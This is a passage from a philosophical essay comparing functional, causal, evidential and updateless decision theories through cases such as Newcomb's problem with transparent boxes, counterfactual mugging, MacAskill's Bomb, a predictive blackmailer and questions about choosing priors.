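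- If the output is "don't", there is an even chance that he was never born, so the value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50.

Under FDT, he should have children, and this holds for any credence above 0.4. A causal reasoner compares 100 with 60 and stays childless.

One of Schwarz's readers objected that the case is impossible because the father's existence didn't depend on his having a child, so under FDT he would have had no reason to make himself miserable by having one. The father might have reasoned about the grandfather as the son reasons about him, but then the grandfather needed a reason too, and so on back to a first ancestor who had no such reason and would have stayed childless. Schwarz answered that the son needs only some reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. This reply seems sufficient, because the first ancestor could have mistakenly believed the same about his own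 father.

Suppose two brothers have a father who followed FDT. Both brothers exist, and neither one's theory affected their father. The brother who follows CDT gets 100, and the one who follows FDT gets 60. This case counts against another reader's objection that the comparison with CDT is unfair because the payoffs change with the theory. That reader thought that a follower of CDT chooses between a good life and a bad one, while a follower of FDT chooses between a bad life and none.

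FDT gives this advice because the man asks what would follow if the function's output changed for everyone, including his father. On the reading Kocurek raises as a possibility, the man would suppose only that he ran a different function. His father would have chosen as before, and the man could stay childless. But on this reading, the agent in the earlier case has no reason to cooperate with her twin. FDT's advocates want the supposition to extend to the twin, and they haven't yet explained why it shouldn't extend to the father as well.

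### A mapping that someone can test

A variant from July 2026, called pragmatic FDT, doesn't try to define sameness or counterpossibles in general. Its follower goes through four steps.

1. She works out which act CDT recommends and how much it is worth.
2. She looks for mappings between her own decision process and other processes. A mapping translates her inputs and outputs into those of the other process.
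3. For each mapping, she finds the policy that would be best if the other process followed it too. She weights the result by her credence that the mapping is real, and otherwise assumes that the world behaves as CDT expects.
4. If any policy found in this way beats the causal act, she adopts the best one. If none does, she follows CDT.

A decision-maker can look for a mapping as an engineer would, by checking whether two machines run the same code, searching for an input on which two programs give different outputs, or running randomised trials on a predictor who claims a good record. The mapping can be partial, covering only the choices that matter. It is easy to find one between the two calculators, but nobody has found a usable one between a person's brain and the US economy.

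Suppose that, on causal grounds, she thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty, so taking both boxes is worth $501,000. Let p be her credence that the prediction maps exactly onto her choice. Taking one box is then worth p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $500,000, which is more than $501,000 if p is above 0.002.

| Predictor | Mapping she can use | What she takes |
|---|---|---|
| Goes by nationality | None, since her choice doesn't set her nationality | Both boxes |
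| Shrewd human with a good gut sense | Weak and unreliable | Usually both boxes |
| Simulates her reasoning | Exact | One box |
| Simulates her, but she can tell if she is the simulation | Exact, and she can treat the two situations differently | One box if simulated, both if real |

Under this proposal, small changes can reverse the advice, as MacAskill claims, and there is a second reversal at the top of the scale, where she collects $1,001,000. Each reversal occurs because a mapping she can use, or a better way to use it, becomes available.

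The verdict on the shrewd human is hard to reconcile with the third step. By the calculation above, she should take one box if she thinks there is more than a 1 in 500 chance that he has followed her reasoning to its conclusion, and a good judge of character might well do so more often than that. Taking both boxes makes sense only if he is instead reading something about her that doesn't vary with her choice, such as her manner.

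Pragmatic FDT keeps a good deal of CDT. The agent starts with causal reasoning and returns to it whenever she can't find a useful mapping, as when the predictor relies on a gene. She also returns to it if others try to extort something from her by exploiting how she reasons about predictions. Two agents in the same situation may rightly act differently because one is better at finding mappings.

An engineer can feed two machines thousands of inputs and see that they always agree, but she can't test the supposition that caused the problem, because she can't make one function give a different output on the same input. She can replace the agent with a different one and see whether the prediction changes. If it does, that shows that a different agent would have faced a different prediction, which causal theorists already accept. They reject pragmatic FDT's assumption that an agent who chooses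 her own policy thereby sets the other process too.

### The cost of doing without functions

Other theories that recommend one box need no impossible suppositions. MacDermott and colleagues compare what someone would have to find out to follow each theory. A follower of EDT only has to observe how often outcomes go with choices. A follower of an updateless version of EDT observes how often outcomes go with whole decision rules, and picks a rule without considering what she has seen in the case at hand. A policy-level version of CDT, like the theory that places a policy node before both act and prediction, would require someone to assign rules to agents at random and record the results, which is at least possible in principle.

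| Theory | Predictor who uses an unknown trait | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless EDT | One box | Cooperate | Refrain |
| Policy-level CDT | Both boxes | Defect | Smoke |
| FDT | Both boxes | Cooperate | Smoke |

MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two theories seem to disagree only about problems that may not be coherent, such as the smoking lesion. But the two also seem to disagree about MacAskill's trait-based predictor, which is a coherent case. This will count in EDT's favour for anyone who finds one-boxing obviously right however the predictor works, though people who would smoke in the smoking lesion will find EDT's answer harder to accept. EDT has logical problems too. Demski notes that an agent that can prove in advance what it will do has no probabilities to work with for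 its other options.

Policy-level CDT avoids both impossible suppositions and the smoking lesion problem, but it defects against a twin, which could matter outside philosophy. Schwarz adapted a reader's example of an aircraft with three identical autopilots, imagining instead three human pilots who control a plane by majority vote. The pilots have the same data and will almost certainly reach the same conclusion. There is a tiny chance that cosmic rays have affected one of them, and if so, it would be best to divert. A pilot's vote makes a difference only if the other two disagree, and if they disagree, something is probably wrong with one of them. So on causal grounds each pilot votes to divert, and the plane never reaches its destination.

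Schwarz, who defends CDT, found this perplexing and thought such a case would be relatively easy to set up. Under EDT, the pilots vote to fly on. Under FDT, they also vote to fly on if their reasoning counts as one function. But the three pilots are not exact copies, even though they are looking at the same instruments, and FDT has no standard yet for how alike they have to be.

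## Whether to keep to a policy after seeing what is in the boxes

Even if FDT's advocates found an exact test for when a predictor has run an agent's decision function, their theory would still face an objection about what the agent can see. In Newcomb's original problem, one box is opaque, so a one-boxer can at least expect to find a million in it. In other cases, the agent knows exactly what she will get from each option. CDT and EDT then both recommend the better option, while FDT sometimes recommends the worse one.

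### Two transparent boxes

Demski's example with two transparent boxes is a case of this kind. The small box holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if he expects that the agent, seeing the large box full, will leave the $1,000. Suppose he is right 99% of the time.

Followers of CDT and EDT take both boxes whatever they see. A follower of FDT leaves the $1,000 if the large box is full, because the predictor tried to work out what her decision function would output when she saw a full box. If the large box is empty, she takes the $1,000, since this predictor doesn't consider what she would do in that case.

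| Theory | If the large box is full | If it is empty | How often it is full | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT and EDT | Take both | Take both | 1% | $11,000 |
| FDT | Leave the $1,000 | Take both | 99% | $990,010 |

Yudkowsky and Soares count this as a success for FDT because its followers nearly always see a million and other people hardly ever do. Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that someone who already sees the million gets $1,000 more by following CDT. She can see the money, yet under FDT she considers what would be in the box if her decision function had a different output.

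The predictor could instead consider what she would do on seeing the large box empty, and fill it if he expects her to leave the $1,000 even then. Her best policy is then to leave the $1,000 if the large box is empty and to take both boxes if it is full, which earns 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990 on average. But one time in a hundred the predictor mistakenly leaves the large box empty, and she gets nothing because she turns down the $1,000 she can see.

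Leaving the $1,000 beside an empty box is harder to accept than leaving it beside a full one, because the person with the empty box has received nothing. Someone who leaves it beside a full box is like Parfit's hitchhiker, who pays a small amount for a large benefit she has already received.

### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT) makes this kind of reasoning explicit. Wei Dai described it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a forum post from August 2009 that, as *Timeline of decision theory* notes, did not yet use the name. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a compact formula for a later version:

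EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f assigns an action to everything the agent might observe. E is a possible history of the world, M(f, E) is the probability of that history if she implements f, and U(E) is its utility. She finds the f with the highest sum of M(f, E)U(E) over all possible histories. When she observes something, she takes the action f assigns to it, without changing the probabilities in the sum.

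The formula closely resembles Meacham's cohesive expected utility. The main difference is that Dai treats the agent as a program, which can affect the world through anything logically connected to its output, including a predictor's model of the program.

An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, as Demski's reply about the sandwiches showed. Dai's example is an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, a program states the probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores higher the more accurate that probability is. The best policy by the program's initial credences is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. It therefore gives 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, as ordinary updating would.

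In Dai's original version, an agent chooses the output for each observation separately, which can leave her choices poorly coordinated. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows it to her and offers her either $10 or $20, but gives her nothing if she would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. If she expects that she would have taken $10 had it landed the other way, she will take $10 now too. If she instead chooses the whole map from observations to outputs at once, she takes $20 however the coin lands.

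UDT and FDT give the same advice when the agent can see what is in the boxes. Demski prefers to defend that advice using UDT, because he can then set aside the problem of supposing that a function has an impossible output. He draws the situation as a tree, with a branch for each way that chance or the agent's choices might go. UDT picks the plan with the best average over the whole tree. The usual standard in game theory also requires the plan to be best from every point onward, including points the plan makes very unlikely.

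### Paying for a coin that landed the wrong way

Barnett's coin toss is a version of the best-known case for UDT, Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). An honest predictor tosses a fair coin, it lands tails, and he asks the agent for $100. If it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000 if he had predicted that she would pay on tails.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

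and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. So the agent would gladly have signed a contract to pay. But she had never heard of the offer until the coin had landed, and the predictor will not come back. Nesov also asks readers to assume that the coin lands the same way in practically every branch of a many-worlds universe, so that no other version of her collects the $10,000.

As in Barnett's version, CDT and EDT recommend refusing, while UDT recommends paying. Anyone who pays ends up $100 poorer than if she had refused and, unlike the hitchhiker, gets nothing in return.

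A reader of Nesov's post tried to make paying look natural with an example. Suppose a lottery for $10,000 is down to its last two tickets, and while you are out, a friend spends $100 on one of them for you. It loses, and he asks for his money back. Many people would pay, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Other readers answered that repaying a friend also keeps the friendship and encourages him to do such favours again, benefits that are missing from Nesov's case.

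In a symmetrical version, the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who would always pay are certain to gain $9,900, while people who would always refuse get nothing. This is a strong argument for treating the two choices as connected. But a follower of EDT who regards her choice after one coin result as evidence of her choice after the other will also pay, even though she refuses in the original case. So the symmetrical version doesn't show that she should ignore how the coin landed.

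### Bomb

In counterfactual mugging, following the policy costs $100. MacAskill's Bomb, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, raises the cost to an agonising death.

The agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to find out which box she would take. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and put nothing there otherwise. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and so had put the bomb in Left.

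The agent is the last person in the universe and has a happy life. Nobody will learn from her choice or predict her again. CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100 to take Right, but according to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left.

To see why, compare the policies before the prediction. Let D be how bad burning to death would be for her, measured in dollars, and suppose that the simulation also sees a bomb and the note. If her policy is to take Left, she meets a bomb only when the predictor makes a mistake, for an expected cost of D ÷ 10²⁴. If her policy is to take Right, she almost always pays the $100. Taking Left is the cheaper policy if

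D < $100 × 10²⁴ = $10²⁶.

Burning to death would thus have to be worse than losing $10²⁶ for Right to be the better policy. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-million risk of such a death to save $100 values avoiding it at no more than $100 million, which is far below the threshold. (If she thinks no amount of money could justify any risk of it, the calculation doesn't apply to her, and she should adopt Right.)

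Dai noticed that the story doesn't specify what the simulation sees. If it sees an empty Left box, a better policy for the agent is to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb. The simulation then takes Left, so the agent almost always finds Left empty and pays nothing.

| Policy | Expected cost if the simulation sees a bomb | Expected cost if the simulation sees no bomb |
|---|---|---|
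| Always take Right | $100 | $100 |
| Always take Left | D ÷ 10²⁴ | D ÷ 10²⁴ |
| Take Left if it is empty, Right if it holds a bomb | About $100 | $100 ÷ 10²⁴ |

In the right-hand column, UDT also recommends taking Right once she sees the bomb, and there is no dispute. MacAskill's objection depends on the version in which the simulation sees a bomb.

### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill thinks FDT's advice in Bomb breaks a basic rule of choice, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this rule, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest utility. In Bomb, she only has to compare losing $100 with burning to death, and she doesn't need to calculate expected utility to see that losing $100 is better.

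The figure of one in 10²⁴ doesn't help the agent once she sees the bomb, because it measures how unlikely she was to end up in this position. Taking Left won't remove the bomb or make her policy succeed in another situation. MacAskill considers FDT's recommendation to take Left much less plausible than the worst advice that CDT or EDT gives in any of the standard cases.

A defender might object that nobody should be completely certain of anything about the world. MacAskill answers that an agent is certain of everything in her evidence, and that a similar rule for near-certainty would work just as well.

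Several of his readers pointed out that Guaranteed Payoffs would forbid much else. Under this rule, Parfit's hitchhiker could not pay her driver, and nobody could leave the $1,000 beside a full transparent box. One reader, who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, added the example of a bet on a fair coin. A good predictor will pay you $2 if you call correctly, but only if he expects that you would pay him $1 if you called wrongly. A policy of paying your losses is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 a bet. But Guaranteed Payoffs requires you to keep your dollar once you have lost, because keeping it then costs you nothing, so the predictor expects you not to pay and never pays you.

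Causal theorists accept these consequences, as they do in the hitchhiker case. The examples therefore don't refute Guaranteed Payoffs, but they show that it isn't a premise both sides share, because someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay has already rejected it.

Another reader thought that people misjudge Bomb because they are bad at weighing tiny chances of disaster. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them $100 and had a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning them to death, although they run much greater risks every day for less. The reader suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average and a policy of taking Right costs about $99.

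This version is less horrifying, and a policy of taking Left looks quite sensible. But a woman who can see the fine in Left must still choose between losing $1,000 and losing $100, and MacAskill's objection applies to her just as well. His argument doesn't depend on the horror, though the horror makes it more vivid.

### A blackmailer who predicts his victims

Schwarz makes a similar objection with a blackmailer who will ruin you unless you pay him $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen to you again, so refusing won't deter anybody. FDT still recommends refusing to pay.

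Schwarz finds FDT's advice to refuse a blackmailer's demand insane. If you were the kind of person who refuses, you probably wouldn't have received the demand, but you have received it, and as he puts it, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits he can't prove this from premises FDT's advocates would accept.

He also points out that FDT values the refusal in an odd way. Refusing scores well because it makes the demand unlikely, so almost all of its value comes from situations in which there is no demand to refuse.

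How good the blackmailer has to be depends on what is at stake. Suppose he misjudges a fraction e of people of each kind, and that ruin would cost you R dollars. A policy of refusing costs e × R on average, and a policy of paying costs (1 − e) × $1. Refusing is the better policy only if

R < (1 − e) ÷ e.

If the blackmailer is wrong about one person in a thousand, refusing is the better policy only if ruin would cost you less than $999, which is too little to count as ruin. Even if he is wrong about only one in a million, it must cost less than $999,999. So a functional reasoner would also pay any ordinary blackmailer who asked for only $1. Schwarz's objection applies only to a predictor far better than any human, though FDT's advocates claim that their theory gives the right advice for such predictors.

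### How the agent came to be there

Demski replies to MacAskill that a decision problem should come with some way of predictably putting agents into it. He calls this the problem's construction, an idea he later developed into his account of calibration. MacAskill's description of Bomb begins with the bomb in view, but it also gives the predictor's rule and error rate. Demski thinks we should judge the agent's choice by those chances. By that standard, taking Left is an excellent gamble, and someone who burns is like a gambler who loses a bet at odds of 10²⁴ to one in his favour, whose loss doesn't make the bet foolish.

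The reader who proposed the coin bet compares critics of FDT to people who call airline passengers morons for boarding a plane that later crashed.

The passengers and the gambler chose before they knew the outcome and can't take their choices back, but the woman looking at the bomb hasn't chosen yet. She is more like a passenger who learns before boarding that the plane will crash and can still stay in the airport. Demski's comparison shows that it isn't foolish to adopt a policy of taking Left, which critics already grant. To show that she should carry out that policy, he also needs the claim that her choice should be judged by the chances before the prediction.

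He does have an argument that the predictor can't be left out of the problem. If the problem consisted only of a visible bomb and a $100 fee, FDT would also recommend taking Right. CDT and EDT treat the two problems as the same, while FDT treats them as very different, because whether there is a bomb depends on how she would respond to one in Bomb but not in the simpler problem.

Some readers tried to avoid the conflict by saying that the agent might be the simulation. One thought that she almost certainly is, given the predictor's accuracy, but this holds only if she would take Left, since an agent who would do so hardly ever meets a real bomb. If she would take Right, she will see a bomb both as the simulation and as the real agent, so she can give the two possibilities about equal credence. Taking Left would then give her an even chance of burning to save her real self $100, so on causal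 grounds she should take Right. Doubt about whether she is the simulation can therefore support either policy, depending on which one she already expects to follow.

In June 2026 a critic of FDT restated MacAskill's objection with a case that the comparison with gambling doesn't cover. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time judges whether each person, if woken, would painfully cut off her own leg thirty years later. He wakes those he expects to do it and leaves the rest asleep. As a policy, cutting off the leg is worthwhile unless losing it would take away almost everything she gains by waking. But after thirty years she is certainly awake, and the critic thinks it would be crazy to injure herself to make her waking more likely.

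This woman's policy worked, and she has had thirty years of life because of it. Her case is therefore closer to the hitchhiker's than to Bomb, where the agent is the victim of a rare mistake. She has to give up much more than the hitchhiker does, and much later. But people who think the hitchhiker should pay have to explain why giving up a leg is different, or accept that the same reasoning applies to her.

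### Comparing the bomb to ransomware

Another defence of FDT, from July 2026, gives the predictor in Bomb a motive. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100. If the company pays, it recovers the data, and if it refuses, it suffers a large loss. But a refusal also hurts the extortionist, who has wasted an attack and may attract the police. He therefore predicts what each company would do and attacks only those he expects to pay.

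The extortionist almost never attacks a company that would refuse to pay. Very occasionally it misjudges one, and the company loses data it could have recovered for $100. On this view, the loss doesn't make the company irrational, because the same policy protects it in every other case. Players in games often accept a loss in one branch for the sake of gains in the rest.

The comparison makes FDT's advice much easier to understand, because few people think a firm is crazy to have a rule against paying ransoms. But real firms usually have other reasons for such a rule. They expect further attacks, other criminals hear about their refusals, and a manager who pays may break a promise to the board. MacAskill removed these kinds of reasons from Bomb by making the agent the last person in the universe. If we remove them from the ransom case too, a causal theorist can say about the firm what she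 said about the woman, that it should have the rule and should pay this once if it can.

The defence is that this is one of game theory's oldest disputes, over whether to honour a commitment that no longer benefits the agent. It includes the concession that the word "rational" doesn't settle the dispute. Still, if the concession is right, critics can use Bomb only to show how much an agent may lose by keeping a commitment of this kind, not to show that FDT has a flaw of its own.

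### Which prior to use

An agent who judges her policy by her earlier credences needs those credences to be reasonably good. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* illustrated this with a rival predictor called No-mega, who gives $10,000 only to people who would refuse to pay Nesov's predictor.

Suppose the agent initially assigns probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Nesov's predictor. A policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. When Nesov's predictor asks for $100, she knows that she hasn't met No-mega, but under UDT her decision still depends on how likely she once thought she was to meet No-mega.

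A mistaken prior can do much more harm in Bomb. One of MacAskill's readers thought that anyone who saw the bomb should conclude that she had probably been misinformed about the predictor. Suppose she began with a one-in-a-million credence that the predictor is a fraud who tosses a fair coin to decide where to put bombs. If she is someone who takes Left, she should see a bomb half the time with a fraud and once in 10²⁴ times with a genuine predictor. After she sees one, ordinary updating makes a fraud about 5 × 10¹⁷ times as likely as a genuine predictor who made a mistake.

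Under UDT she keeps her original one-in-a-million credence when she calculates the value of each policy. Taking Left on seeing a bomb now has an expected cost of about D ÷ 2,000,000, because of the possible fraud, and taking Right still costs about $100. So Left is the better policy only if

D < $200 million.

A tiny initial doubt has lowered the threshold from $10²⁶ to a figure that many people would say understates how bad it is to burn to death. UDT can therefore recommend taking Right in any realistic version of the story. But this protects her only if she had the doubt at the start. If she never considered fraud, she follows her policy and takes the box with the bomb, although the sight of the bomb should have made her suspicious. A causal reasoner who overlooked the same possibility would be safe, because she only needs to see the bomb to avoid that box.

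Defenders of UDT can say that a good prior would include the possibility of fraud and many other surprises. Martín Soto doubts that this is enough. He argues in *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* that a prior can cover only so much, which is far less than an agent would need to know to commit to anything for ever. He thinks the problem is worst when other agents are involved, because they make the world so much more complex.

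Keeping to a policy can go badly when others have committed to policies of their own. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who sees that the other can't or won't swerve does best to swerve. But an updateless driver may have judged beforehand that giving way to stubborn opponents would encourage them to be stubborn, and so adopted a policy of never swerving. If the other driver reasoned in the same way from a different prior, they crash. An extortionist could likewise adopt a policy of attacking companies whether or not they will pay, in which case refusing to pay no longer protects them.

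A compromise is to let the prior improve slowly. One part of the agent chooses policies and revises them occasionally, while another part learns quickly and carries them out. Such an agent might pay in counterfactual mugging for years and then stop. This reduces the damage from an early mistake, but each revision also gives the agent a chance to abandon a commitment that predictors were relying on. The more she learns before settling on a policy, the less she can gain from committing early.

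It is also unclear how early a prior she should use. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. She might once have been unsure of the digit, but it could never have been different. If she used a prior from before she knew any arithmetic, she would pay for the sake of an impossible reward. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni questions whether anyone ever occupied such a standpoint, since no earlier self existed "in a void" before knowing whether she would be born. DiGiovanni also suspects that people confuse intending to follow a policy with being committed to it. If they could still have decided otherwise, they may be accepting the disadvantages of a commitment without getting its benefits.

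Dai himself wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that he wasn't sure the theory was even on the right track. One of his worries, which he also raised about Bomb, is that UDT leaves no room for an agent's special concern for herself. Suppose a woman is about to be copied, and one of the two resulting people will choose between one scoop of ice cream for herself and two scoops for the other. Before the copying, she hopes the chooser will give the two scoops away, since she can then expect one scoop on average instead of half a scoop. Once she finds that she is the chooser, she wants the single scoop for herself, but UDT requires her to act on her earlier preference.
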